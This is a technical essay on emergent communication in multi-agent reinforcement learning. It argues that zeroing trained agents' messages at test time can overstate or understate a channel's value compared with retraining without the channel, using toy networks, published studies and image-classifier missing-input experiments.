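# Removing a communication channel from trained agents: why the test misleads, and what retraining from scratch measures

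## Agents that learn to send messages, and two ways to take the messages away

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several neural networks learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment, often for a shared reward. Researchers commonly give these agents a communication channel, an input through which one agent receives what another sends. The agents learn during training what to send, if anything. To test whether trained agents use the channel, researchers often delete the messages and check whether the reward falls. They can also train a second set of agents without a channel and compare the two sets. These tests measure different quantities, and their results can conflict.

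### The agents and the channel

An agent here is a policy network, a function with adjustable weights that takes in a list of numbers and outputs a probability for each available action. Some of the input numbers describe the agent's observation o, and the rest encode the message m from another agent. The network computes π(a | o, m), the probability of action a given the observation and the message. An agent that can send messages has extra outputs for choosing what to send. The sender of a message is called the speaker, and the recipient is called the listener. In many games every agent is both.

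*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) gives a small example. Two agents share a 6×6 grid with two goals. At each step, each agent stays put or moves one cell, and sends one bit that its partner receives on the next step. The bit has no preassigned meaning. The pair earns 1 point when the agents stand on different goals, loses 0.1 if both stand on the same goal, and loses 0.01 for every step.

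The agents learn only from reward. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1: R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . One simple training rule, REINFORCE, shifts the weights after each choice in the direction (R − V)∇log π(a | o, m), where V is an estimate of the expected return. An action becomes more probable in that situation if the return was higher than the estimate, and less probable if it was lower. The same rule can adjust the speaker's choice of symbol.

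Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) set out an early version of this arrangement with deep networks in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their channel is discrete, so an agent picks each message from a fixed set of symbols. Messages have no direct effect on the environment or the reward, and economists call such messages cheap talk. The symbols have no meanings or rules of use until the agents develop them through play, as Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) explain in their survey of the field, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*.

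A common way to feed a symbol to a network is as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the position of the chosen symbol and 0 everywhere else. With four symbols, the second is written (0, 1, 0, 0). The list (0, 0, 0, 0) is not a message, because it doesn't represent any of the symbols.

Messages carry no penalty and have no direct effect on the environment, so they can change the reward only by changing how the agents that receive them act. Foerster and colleagues point out that this makes them hard to learn. A useful message brings the speaker no reward unless the listener happens to interpret it correctly and act on it, and if the listener doesn't, training discourages the speaker from sending it again. Training can therefore easily end with no agent using the channel, even where a good protocol exists.

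*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) studies two simulated robot arms that move a shared object, where only one arm's controller knows the target. When the sender followed a script using four symbols, the pair's success rate was 0.936. When the sender had to learn its own use of four symbols, the rate was 0.562, compared with 0.494 when it sent no messages. The difference between those last two rates was not statistically significant over 25 runs per condition (p = 0.400).

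### What it means to use a channel, and why anyone asks

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish two requirements for communication. A speaker shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. A listener shows positive listening if its behaviour changes with the message it receives. Positive signalling can occur without positive listening. In simple matrix games, Lowe and colleagues trained agents whose messages predicted their next action, but their partners ignored the messages almost entirely.

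They describe both definitions as very loose. The formal version of positive listening compares the listener's behaviour under some real message with its behaviour under a vector of zeros. A listener that merely malfunctions when it receives zeros would satisfy this definition, taken literally.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) takes the two terms from the small games that prompted them and applies them to language-model agents that pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. Here, positive signalling means that one can decode from the message whether the sender's own answer was correct, and positive listening means that the receiver's predictions change when the message is absent.

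In a referential game, the speaker sees which of two pictures is the target and the listener must pick it out. If the listener does this reliably with no other clue to the target, the pair must be communicating. But Lazaridou and Baroni note that when agents move and act in a world, communication is only one of several things that can help them, and the first question about an emergent language is whether the agents use it in any meaningful way. They may instead coordinate by pushing, guiding or pointing, or settle into a fixed convention that needs no messages, such as always passing on the left.

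In one of Chauhan and Bera's tasks, two humanoid robots carry an object by fixed handles, and each feels the other's movements through the load. Their success rate was 0.999 without messages and 1.000 with every channel tried, including one that passed on all the hidden information. In another task, an aerial observer sees which of four sectors holds a goal, and a ground vehicle must drive there with no physical contact between the two. The success rate was 0.983 with a learned channel, while the best scripted controller without a channel reached 0.242. A high score with the channel on is therefore not enough to tell how much the channel contributed.

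This matters beyond the agents' designers because, as Lowe and colleagues mention, people may want to read agents' messages to detect faults, assess performance or decide how far to trust a system. Someone who monitors messages that listeners ignore will learn little about how the agents coordinate. Lowe and colleagues also raise a problem with comparing algorithms. If agents trained by one method outscore agents trained by another, the better method may have produced better communication or simply better actions.

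Both concerns have become more pressing with language models. In some recent systems, one model passes another its key-value cache, the internal record a transformer builds as it processes text. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) observe in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* that this leaves no transcript a person could read directly. They add that a higher benchmark score does not show that the receiver used the content of the cache, because merely receiving an extra input may disturb the receiver in ways that improve its score.

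### Two tests and three returns

In test-time removal, the experimenter takes messages away from agents that learned with them and lets the agents keep playing without further training. Zeroing is a way of doing this by setting every number in the message input to 0. The other test uses a retrained baseline, which consists of agents that start from new random weights and complete the whole of training with no usable channel. Together, the two tests involve three average returns.

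| Average return | During training | During testing |
|---|---|---|
| J(with) | channel works | channel works |
| J(zeroed) | channel works | every number in the message input is 0 |
| J(without) | no usable channel | no usable channel |

The first two rows describe the same agents with the same weights. The third describes different agents. Two differences follow:

removal drop = J(with) − J(zeroed)

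value of the channel = J(with) − J(without)

The removal drop minus the value of the channel is J(without) − J(zeroed). The removal drop therefore overstates the channel's value exactly when agents whose messages are zeroed score lower than agents trained without a channel. Suppose a pair of agents scores 10 with its channel and 6 when its messages are replaced with zeros, while a pair trained without a channel scores 10. The removal drop is 4, but the value of the channel is 0.

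Removing a channel after training can also understate what it contributed. In *CoMIX* (2023), a training method for cooperating agents, cutting all communication after training lowered completion of a load-carrying task from 82.07% to 77.78%. After the cut, agents received outdated messages rather than zeros. The researchers also trained a version without communication, and concluded from the comparison that exchanging messages had helped agents learn skills they kept after the channel was cut. If so, the drop in completion doesn't reflect everything the channel contributed.

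Test-time removal is appealing because it takes only a small change to the evaluation code, needs no further training, and tests the agents whose behaviour is in question. Retraining a baseline at least doubles the amount of training, and because results vary from run to run, a fair comparison needs several runs on each side. Even in the tiny games that Lowe and colleagues studied, one run took 250,000 episodes, and they generally averaged over ten runs.

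Hill and colleagues tested removal on the grid game described above by replacing every message between a trained pair of agents with 0. The success rate fell from 89.4% to 88.6%. When they limited how far the agents could see, the same replacement lowered it from 31.89% to 30.26%. They read the first result as confirmation that the agents actively use the messages. That seems too strong for a gap of 0.8 points, which would need roughly 12,000 independent test episodes per condition to exceed two standard errors. This replacement is less unfamiliar to the listener than most, though, because 0 is one of the game's two legal symbols and the listener received it during training.

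Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025) ran both tests on one system in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their environments, an agent that sees the location of a buried reward can send any of 20 symbols to a partner that has to dig for it. Separate agents trained without communication did worse than those trained with the proposed channel. Yoshida and Taniguchi also replaced the trained agents' messages, once with random values and once with zeros. Performance fell significantly both times, which they took to confirm meaningful communication. However, the symbols enter the network as one-hot vectors, so the listener had never received a message of all zeros. The retrained baseline gives their conclusion some support that the zeroing result alone could not.

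Researchers have used retrained baselines since at least 2016, when Foerster and colleagues plotted their communicating agents against a no-communication baseline. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning for Navigation via Structured State Abstraction* (2023) describes training agents in the same scenario without a channel as the way to detect whether communication emerged.

Some experiments fit neither test. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), agents learn partly from episodes that a learned model of the environment generates. The researchers blocked communication when agents acted in the real environment but allowed it in the generated episodes, and they state that they did not test training the model without communication. With language models, the baseline is often the same model working alone. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human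 Social Learning)* (2026), for example, measures gains against matched runs in isolation. A "no communication" row in a results table can therefore mean several things, and readers need to check what the agents had experienced before they lost the messages.

### The 2019 warning

Lowe and colleagues argue against test-time removal in two short passages among their closing recommendations. The first is about detecting useful communication. They argue that a lower reward after removing the channel at test time does not prove the messages were useful, because "neural networks are notoriously sensitive to their input distribution". Setting the messages to 0 changes that distribution, which may make a network fail even if the messages contain no useful information. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a network was trained on and those it is tested on. To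 detect communication, they recommend causal measures instead, chiefly one they call the causal influence of communication, which tracks how a listener's behaviour responds to a change of message.

The second passage considers how a researcher could show that communication helps one algorithm more than another by comparing each algorithm's reward with and without it. Lowe and colleagues say that each algorithm should be trained from scratch both with and without communication, rather than having the channel removed at test time, to avoid distribution shift.

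They also consider a higher reward after adding a channel sufficient evidence that the agents are communicating. They don't consider it necessary evidence, because agents without a channel may reach a similar reward by learning a convention.

This is an argument, not an experimental finding. For the claim about sensitivity, the paper cites *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), by Szegedy and colleagues, which concerns image classifiers. Lowe and colleagues alter messages in their own experiments, for instance by replacing them with random symbols throughout training, but they never zero the messages of trained agents and measure the return. The argument gives a good reason to distrust a drop in return after messages are removed, but it doesn't establish how often such a drop misleads, or by how much.

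Lazaridou and Baroni later credited the same paper with the view that a drop in success after removing the channel proves little, but they gave a different reason from the paper's. They said the extra network capacity that comes with a channel may have helped the agents learn. This concern is separate from distribution shift, and it applies equally to a comparison with agents trained without the channel.

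A direct check of the warning would measure all three returns for agents whose messages certainly carry nothing useful. The 2019 paper does not include such a check, so the evidence has to come from the arithmetic of what a zero does inside a trained network, experiments outside multi-agent learning on networks given unfamiliar or missing inputs, and studies of communicating agents that each address part of the question.

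## What setting messages to zero does inside a trained agent

The check missing from the 2019 paper can be done by hand on a network with three weights, using a task in which the message carries no information.

### An agent whose message never changes

A listener sees an observation o, which is 1 or 2 equally often, and chooses between two actions. Action A is right when o = 1, and action B is right when o = 2. The speaker sends the same symbol in every episode, and the listener's network receives it as the number m = 1. Since the symbol never varies, it gives the listener no information.

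The network computes a score s = wo + um + b, where w is the weight on the observation o, u is the weight on the message m, and b is the bias, a constant that the network adds whatever the input. The probability of B is 1/(1 + exp(−s)). At test time the agent picks B if s is positive and A otherwise.

Suppose training raises the log-probability of the right action by small steps along the gradient. Each weight then changes in proportion to an error δ multiplied by that weight's input, where δ is 1 minus the probability of B when B is right, and 0 minus that probability when A is right. So w changes in proportion to δ × o, u to δ × m, and b to δ × 1. Because m is always 1, u and b change by the same amount in every episode, and if both start at zero, they stay equal throughout training. The same is true of REINFORCE, which uses a different error but multiplies it by the same inputs. The task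 requires a threshold between o = 1 and o = 2, and the network stores half of it in the bias b and half in the message weight u.

With continued training, all three weights keep growing, but their ratios settle. Because some setting of the weights gets every case right, the ratios approach those that give the widest margin for weights of a given overall size. With u = b, a margin of at least 1 on each side requires w + 2b ≤ −1 and 2w + 2b ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w = 2 and u = b = −1.5, so the score tends towards a multiple of 4o − 3m − 3.

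| Observation | Right action | Score with m = 1 | Score with m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o = 1 | A | −2, so A | +1, so B |
| o = 2 | B | +2, so B | +5, so B |

Zeroing the message removes half of the threshold, so the agent chooses B every time and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. An agent trained on the observation alone learns a multiple of 2o − 3 and scores 100%. The original agent also scores 100% when its message is swapped for one from another episode, because all episodes have the same symbol. The removal drop is therefore 50 percentage points, although the value of the channel is 0.

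This result doesn't depend on how long training lasts. With u = b, the zeroed score at o = 1 is w + b. That is half of 2w + 2b, the score at o = 2 with the message present. Any such agent that gets o = 2 right with its message therefore gets o = 1 wrong without it.

The result depends on how the designer numbered the observations. If they are 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 2, the same training produces an agent that performs just as well when its messages are set to zero. Zeroing moves the score at o = 0 from 2b to b, which is still negative, and raises the score at o = 1 further above zero. The task and the empty message are the same, but the removal drop goes from 50 points to 0.

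Real channels have more than one symbol, which changes the size of the effect. The entries of a one-hot vector always add up to 1, so their weights can together act as a bias. If a speaker picks uniformly at random among K symbols, and the listener's weights start at zero and are trained by plain gradient descent, each symbol's weight changes on average 1/K as much as the bias. After training, the message supplies 1/(K + 1) of the threshold, which is a half for one symbol, a fifth for four and under 5% for twenty. Setting messages to zero therefore affects listeners most when the speaker almost always sends the same symbol. Optimisers such as Adam, which take relatively larger steps for weights with small gradients, increase the message's share.

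Setting messages to zero can disrupt a larger network in more places. The message feeds many hidden units, each with its own threshold, and zeroing it can shift all those thresholds at once. An agent with memory carries the disturbance from one step to the next. A wrong move can also take the agent to states it rarely visited in training.

Trained agents can have substantial weights on messages that barely affect their actions. Lowe and colleagues suggest measuring the overall size of the first-layer weights attached to the message. If it is 0, the listener cannot be responding to messages. In their matrix games, changing the message almost never changed the listener's action, yet these weights were about as large as those attached to the payoffs, which the agents did need. Zeroing the messages could therefore have harmed those agents, though whether it would have is unknown.

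### The parts of a removal drop

The gap between the removal drop and the value of the channel, J(without) − J(zeroed), mixes two effects, and a fourth return separates them. Suppose the experimenter draws each received message afresh from those that this listener would normally get in the situation it sees. The input is then familiar, but it tells the listener nothing beyond what it already knows. Call the return under this treatment J(resampled), and define

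lost chance = J(without) − J(resampled)

damage = J(resampled) − J(zeroed).

The removal drop is the sum of the channel's value, lost chance and damage. Damage is the harm from giving the network an input it never received in training. Lost chance arises because agents in the retrained baseline had all of training to learn a strategy that works without messages, while agents trained with messages had no incentive to learn one.

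Two more invented tasks show how far these parts can differ. In the first, a prize worth 100 lies behind one of two doors, and the speaker says which. The listener can also peek for a fee of 20, but with messages it never needs to. When the experimenter zeroes the messages, the listener opens the same door every time and earns 50 on average. Agents trained without messages learn to peek and earn 80.

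The other task is a maze whose exit is worth 100, never moves, and is hard to find by chance. Messages guide the listener to the exit early in training, and eventually it learns to get there without them. Agents trained without messages never find the exit.

| | J(with) | J(resampled) | J(zeroed) | J(without) | Removal drop | Value of the channel | Lost chance | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
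| Constant message | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Two doors | 100 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Fixed maze | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

The two-door listener never malfunctions. Without information, it opens a door at random because its training didn't equip it to do anything else. The removal drop would therefore overstate the channel's value even if the listener were familiar with zeros. Correcting only for distribution shift would not fix this error.

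The maze shows how J(without) − J(zeroed) can be negative when training with a channel leaves agents with skills that training in silence doesn't produce. The *CoMIX* researchers suspected a similar effect, and *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) builds a training method around it. Agents begin by sharing information and learn to reconstruct it from their own experience, and training then gradually reduces the sharing to nothing. The resulting agents act without messages and approach or surpass agents trained with QMIX, a standard algorithm for teams that don't communicate. They had time to adapt to silence, unlike agents whose messages disappear suddenly at test time, but the result still means that J(without) is not a ceiling on what silent agents can achieve.

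The extra training signals that come with a channel can also improve performance. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), some agents that trained on language objectives but never exchanged a message outperformed non-communicating agents without language training.

Setting messages to zero can also improve performance. A plausible but wrong message may send a listener to the far corner of the map, while a row of zeros happens to leave it where it is.

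Published numbers come close to this split in one case. The agents in *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) share raw observations instead of learned messages. The experiments include three kinds of agent:

- Own-view agents trained on their own observations only.
- Zero-filled agents trained on everyone's observations, and received zeros at test time for whatever failed to arrive.
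- Prediction-filled agents also trained on everyone's observations, but a separate model supplied its best guess for whatever was missing.

At test time, the probability that an observation got through varied uniformly from 0 to 1 between episodes. The experiments covered six tasks and four learning algorithms, with three training runs for each combination.

In 15 of the 24 combinations, the zero-filled agents had a lower average score than the own-view agents, which were trained without shared information. Some of these gaps are small, but the count is still surprising because the zero-filled agents received about half of their teammates' observations. The prediction-filled agents had a higher average score than the zero-filled agents in all 24 combinations.

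| Task and algorithm | Own-view | Prediction-filled | Zero-filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task SL, QMIX | −24.9 | −25.1 | −40.5 |
| Task HS, independent Q-learning | −114.5 | −29.6 | −64.0 |

If the predictions stand in for resampled messages, nearly all of the shortfall in the first row is damage from the zeros. The zero-filled agents score 15.6 points below the own-view agents, and replacing the zeros with predictions recovers 15.4 of those points. In the second row, the zero-filled agents score 34.4 points below the agents given predictions, but still 50.5 points above the own-view agents. Predictions are only a rough substitute for resampled messages, because some observations still got through, which raises the scores of both kinds of agent that could receive them, and because the prediction model adds knowledge of its own. Even so, zero-filling at test time clearly left agents below the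 own-view baseline in one setting and far above it in another, so no fixed correction can turn the drop from removing a channel into a measure of the channel's value.

### What a zero can be

"Setting the messages to zero" describes an operation on numbers, and its meaning depends on how the agents encode messages.

Under one-hot coding, a row of zeros is an illegal input, but it lies at distance 1 from each legal symbol, while any two legal symbols lie √2 apart. A check for unusual inputs based on distance alone would therefore not flag the zeros. They cause trouble because some legal symbol has always contributed its weight to the sum, and now none does. The same issue arises when researchers blank out pixels to test an image classifier, or zero the cache that one language model passes to another.

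Where messages are lists of real numbers, zero may be an ordinary value. *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* (2019) introduces NDQ, a method that deliberately makes it one. During training, a penalty pulls each number in a message towards an average of 0 unless it helps to predict what the receiver will do, so useless numbers end up scattered around 0. At test time, the agents drop the numbers whose averages are closest to 0, and the receiver replaces them with zeros. The receiver saw values near zero constantly during training, and they always meant that there was nothing to report.

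Zero can also be a legal symbol with its own meaning, as in the one-bit channel of Hill and colleagues. Replacing every message with a legal symbol avoids the illegal input but still sends a message, and the listener may have learned a response to it.

A message can also be unfamiliar to the listener even when each of its symbols is valid. Słowik, Hamilton and colleagues (2020), in *Structural Inductive Biases in Emergent Communication*, trained speakers to describe a target in three symbols from a vocabulary of ten. They then replaced only the first symbol, trying each of the other nine, and the listener's accuracy at identifying the target fell in every case. They take this as evidence that the agents rely on the channel, which is surely right in a game where the listener has no other clue. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because an altered message may be the speaker's message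 for a different target or a string the speaker never sends. The game has 10 × 6 × 8 = 480 possible targets, and the trained speaker gives each target one fixed message, so it never sends at least 520 of the 1,000 possible three-symbol strings at test time.

In other systems, agents can choose to say nothing, and the system represents that choice as a zero. Listeners will be used to zeros only if speakers actually stay silent. *MUTE* (2026), which studies how to reduce traffic between agents, tested a gate that let agents send an empty message. Agents with the gate still communicated at close to 100% of opportunities, like those without it. Adding a direct penalty for communicating lowered the rate. The fact that a design allows empty messages therefore doesn't show that the listener has ever received one. *Message-Dropout* (2019) ensures that listeners experience missing messages by deleting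 messages at random during training.

Attention-based agents may have no message input to set to zero. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, the message to an agent is a learned weighting of its teammates' states and its own. Cutting communication restricts the weighting to the agent itself, so it still receives a full vector, computed from its own state alone. The paper tested this on simulated robots whose joints were divided among several agents. Without messages, the mean reward went from 1,574 to 1,657 on a four-legged robot split among four agents, and from 2,527 to 982 on a two-legged robot split between two. Each condition had three runs, and the standard deviation around the mean of 982 was 1,303, so one or two bad runs could account for much of the drop.

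### When zeroing misses a message that matters

Zeroing can also fail in the opposite direction, as another tiny network shows. Suppose the observation x is −1 or +1 and determines the right action, and the message m always repeats x. Training changes the weights on x and m identically, so the trained score is w(x + m), with w positive. Zeroing the message halves the score but never changes its sign, so accuracy stays at 100% and the removal drop is 0.

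This listener does respond to its messages. If the experimenter delivers the opposite symbol, the two terms cancel, the score becomes 0, and a nearly certain choice becomes a 50/50 one. Zeroing the messages causes no drop in performance, which correctly indicates that the channel has no value, because the observation is sufficient by itself. But anyone who took this result to mean that the listener ignores its messages would wrongly conclude that a faulty or hostile speaker couldn't mislead it.

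This kind of redundancy is common because agents in the same environment often see related things. Lowe and colleagues checked for it by training separate classifiers to predict an agent's next action with and without that agent's message as an input. Leaving out the message did not significantly reduce accuracy, which suggests that the payoff matrix both agents saw already supplied the same information.

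If messages decide the outcome in 2% of episodes, removing them can lower the success rate by at most two points, and a test of a few hundred episodes won't reliably detect that. Removing only part of the message content can also miss a channel that greatly improves performance. In a coordination game called hallway, two agents start at different distances from a goal and win only if they arrive together. Agents trained with QMIX, which doesn't use messages, lose about half of their games. The NDQ agents in *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* win every game, even after the experimenters delete 80% of the message content, starting with the least informative part. The remaining 20% holds everything the agents need, so the test shows no drop even though the channel raises the win rate by about 50 points.

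### Two published tests, read again

Removing messages is still standard advice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, recommends "ablations that remove, delay, corrupt, or restrict messages" but doesn't specify whether to remove them before or after training.

A test by Hill and colleagues on a 6×6 grid shows that a small drop in performance after removing messages is weak evidence. Replacing each one-bit message with 0 lowered success by 0.8 percentage points and raised the average number of steps from 4.39 to 4.43. When the agents could see only three cells, the same change lowered success by 1.63 points, and Hill and colleagues concluded that limited vision made the channel more valuable.

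Even the larger drop would need about 6,400 independent test episodes per condition to exceed two standard errors. Hill and colleagues give no episode counts or error intervals for these comparisons, and they don't state how many pairs of agents they trained. The number of pairs matters more, because extra test episodes only make the estimate more precise for the pair being tested. Another pair with different starting weights might have learned to use the bit differently, or not at all.

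Setting messages to zero doesn't change those that were already 0. If a speaker sends 0 nine times out of ten, the test alters one message in ten, and we would expect a small drop in performance even from a listener that depends on the rare 1. If the speaker sends both symbols equally often, the same drop suggests that the bit hardly matters.

Hill and colleagues' second piece of evidence is that a listener's moves vary with the message it has just received. One agent moved up on 13.54% of steps after a 0 and on 4.53% after a 1. But in the version of the game they used for this measurement, both agents see both goals. The speaker's bit and the listener's move each depend on where the goals are, so they can vary together even if the listener ignores the bit. Only the replacement test changes the message itself, and that change had almost no effect on success. The more natural reading is that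 the bit contributed little to the trained agents' performance on this grid, at least when the alternative was a constant 0.

They also trained agents without communication, but on larger grids. On a 10×10 grid those agents never succeeded, while agents with the learned bit succeeded 30.8% of the time. On a 15×15 grid the rates were 0% and 12.2%. These gaps are much larger than the drops from removing the channel, but the two can't be compared because the larger grids also came with a shorter range of vision and a looser definition of success, which was reaching separate goals within 200 steps instead of going straight to them. No single setting has all three returns. The agents without communication may also have failed to learn at all, since their success rate was exactly 0%, and in that case the gaps would reflect a weak baseline rather than the value of the bit.

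Yoshida and Taniguchi, who developed MARL-CPC, ran a better-designed test on two tasks, replacing messages with either random values or zeros. We can work out what zeroing can and can't do from the simpler task. Two agents each choose left or right, and each earns 1 for matching a hidden state and −0.1 for missing it. Only one agent sees the state. Each agent can send one of five symbols before they choose.

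Without a usable message, the uninformed agent earns an average of (1 − 0.1)/2 = 0.45 whatever it does, because left and right are equally likely. Neither zeroing the messages nor retraining without them can change that average. J(zeroed) and J(without) must therefore be equal for this agent, so the removal drop equals the value of the channel, even though the zeros are an illegal input.

The informed agent has no such protection, because in this design each agent's network receives all the messages, including its own. It may therefore have learned to read the state from its own message as well as from its observation. Zeroing the whole message vector could then make it choose wrongly although it has lost no information. A pair without communication should earn 1 + 0.45 = 1.45 in total, so a total reliably below 1.45 with messages zeroed would be a sign of damage.

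The other task is the digging game described earlier, played on a 4×4 grid, where scores can fall much lower. Each unrewarded step subtracts 0.01 and an episode can last 1,000 steps, so an agent that keeps digging in one empty cell loses 10. This gives an agent trained without messages a strong incentive to learn to search the 16 cells, while an agent trained with messages has only needed to go where they point. When its messages are removed, the drop in its score may therefore reflect the lost chance to learn to search and the damage done by the removal, as well as the value of the channel.

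The random replacement is the more convincing half of this test. If the random values were ordinary symbols, as the set-up suggests, the listener had received each of them in training, so the fall in performance can't be due to an illegal input and must mean that the agents' behaviour depends on which symbol arrives. The size of the fall still doesn't measure how much the channel helps, because a random symbol can send the digger to the wrong cell. Choosing a new random symbol at every step may also produce sequences unfamiliar to an agent whose partner was describing a reward that doesn't move.

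Yoshida and Taniguchi evaluated each replacement over 100 trials but did not state how many separately trained pairs those trials covered. They also trained agents without communication on both tasks. They therefore report returns for MARL-CPC with messages intact, with messages replaced, and with no communication during training, but in separate charts that support separate arguments. Comparing the zeroed agents with those trained without communication would have shown how much of each drop in return after removal was an artefact.

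### All three returns on one task

*Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* reports the three returns together, with QMIX as the baseline without a channel. In a task called independent search, two agents look for landmarks in separate 5×5 rooms. Neither can affect the other or tell it anything useful, so the value of a channel should be 0. An agent earns 1 point for each step it spends on its landmark, and an episode lasts 100 steps.

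| Average team reward | All messages delivered | All messages cut |
|---|---|---|
| NDQ | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Attention-based messages added to QMIX | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| QMIX, no messages | 96.0 | not applicable |

Both removal drops are 0, which matches the value of both channels, so zeroing raises no false alarm here. This is expected for NDQ, because its training pulls useless messages towards zero, the value that replaces them. The attention-based agents have no such penalty, yet their score didn't drop either, which is evidence that removing an empty channel doesn't necessarily break a trained network. This evidence comes from an easy task, though, where agents reach the same score under every method and can tolerate considerable disturbance without choosing a different action.

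The same paper has learning curves for all three conditions on six combat maps from the video game StarCraft II. NDQ outperforms QMIX when all messages get through, and its win rate drops dramatically when none do. The researchers treat the drop as proof that communication explains NDQ's performance. The comparison with QMIX supports that claim better, because it doesn't depend on how the trained network responds to zeroed messages. But QMIX is an imperfect retrained baseline, because it lacks both NDQ's channel and the penalties that shape NDQ's messages, and those penalties also influence what the agents learn.

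## Experiments on networks given unfamiliar or missing inputs

Lowe and colleagues base their warning on the general claim that neural networks are very sensitive to changes in the distribution of their inputs. This is true only of some networks and some changes. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, but a smaller body of work on game-playing agents is closer to the case of a listener that loses its messages.

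### Changes that someone searched for

Szegedy and colleagues started with photographs that an image classifier labelled correctly. They used an optimisation procedure to adjust the pixels to increase the classifier's error, while keeping the changes too small for a person to notice. The classifier then labelled the altered photographs incorrectly. Researchers call such images adversarial examples.

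Adversarial examples are weak evidence about the effect of replacing a message with zeros. They are found by searching for the change that most damages a particular network's performance, whereas an experimenter who zeroes a message chooses the replacement without using any information about the network. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and every weight is either +w or −w. Moving each input by ε in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by nεw. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about √n × εw. Searching therefore multiplies the effect by about √n, which is 388 for a colour image of 224×224 pixels (150,528 numbers) and 2 for a message of four numbers. Real networks are not weighted sums, but the calculation shows how a change in a chosen direction can do severe damage even when a random change of the same size is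 harmless.

Zeroing a message is also a much larger change than an adversarial one. Under one-hot coding, it moves one number the full distance from 1 to 0. A classifier's failure on invisible changes is therefore weak evidence about whether zeroing will make an agent fail. Experiments that replace a large part of the input with a value fixed in advance are more relevant.

### Removing most of an image

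Researchers studying image classifiers encountered the problem with test-time removal at about the same time. Many methods are meant to rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a classifier's decision, and researchers commonly checked a ranking by deleting the top pixels and measuring how far accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that accuracy might fall merely because the classifier had not been trained on images with missing pixels.

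Their alternative, remove and retrain (ROAR), replaces the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the dataset's average colour. For each condition, they train five new networks from random initial weights on the altered training images and test them on the altered test images.

As a control, they also removed pixels at random. The results on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, correspond to the three returns for a communication channel.

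| Networks and images | Accuracy | Counterpart for a channel |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on whole images | 76.68% | J(with) |
| Trained on whole images, tested with 90% of pixels replaced | 0.5% | J(zeroed) |
| Trained and tested with 90% of pixels replaced | 63.53% | J(without) |

Removing the pixels from trained networks' inputs lowers accuracy by about 76 points, but networks trained without those pixels from the start do only 13 points worse than networks trained and tested with all of them. More than four fifths of the drop therefore doesn't measure the value of the missing pixels. Hooker and colleagues interpret the gap between the two results as a sign of distribution shift. Some of it may instead arise because the new networks could learn during training to recognise objects from scattered pixels, while the original networks had no chance to. The experiment has no condition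 that would separate these two explanations.

Three widely used methods for ranking pixels by importance seemed to work when Hooker and colleagues deleted pixels without retraining the network. With retraining, all three did worse than a random ranking at finding the pixels that mattered.

### A wrong ranking that looks right

Hooker and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset in which they knew the right answer. Each example has 16 features, and its label depends only on whether a hidden number z is positive. The features are

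x = az/10 + dη + ε/10.

Here a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four numbers in a are nonzero, so only the first four features depend on z. The random number η is noise shared by all the features, and ε is further noise. They fitted a linear model by least squares and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones.

Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the top features in this ranking were the ones that mattered, but with retraining it didn't fall until all twelve uninformative features were gone.

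A version with three features shows why. Let x₁ = z/10 + η, x₂ = 2z/10 + η and x₃ = η, each with a tiny amount of separate noise. x₃ doesn't depend on z, but least squares still gives it a large weight because subtracting it cancels the shared noise. The fitted score is a multiple of x₂ − x₃, which is z/5, and the model is almost always right. If an experimenter sets x₃ to 0, the score becomes z/5 + η, in which the noise is five times as strong as the signal, and accuracy drops by about 44 points to about 56%. A model trained on only x₁ and x₂ learns x₂ − x₁, which is z/10, and is again almost always right, so x₃ adds almost nothing to accuracy when the model can be retrained without it.

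This model is linear, so the effect does not depend on anything peculiar to neural networks. The value 0 is x₃'s average, but in training x₃ was never 0 while the other two features contained a large η. Resampling x₃ to fit the other two features would do no harm, because together they determine η (it equals 2x₁ − x₂). Similarly, a legal and common message may still mislead a listener if it doesn't fit what the listener sees.

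### How the network represents an absence

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Hooker and colleagues' method as one of the more defensible tests because it controls for distribution shift, although *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) argues that it can introduce biases of its own. Later work has examined more closely how blanks affect a network and whether some kinds do less harm.

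Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16×16 patches of ImageNet photographs and gave the photographs to ResNet-50, the same kind of network that Hooker and colleagues used. Its answers shifted towards a few unrelated categories, including "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a photograph scattered with black squares looks a bit like. Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, most of its answers had little to do with what remained visible. Its answers changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first.

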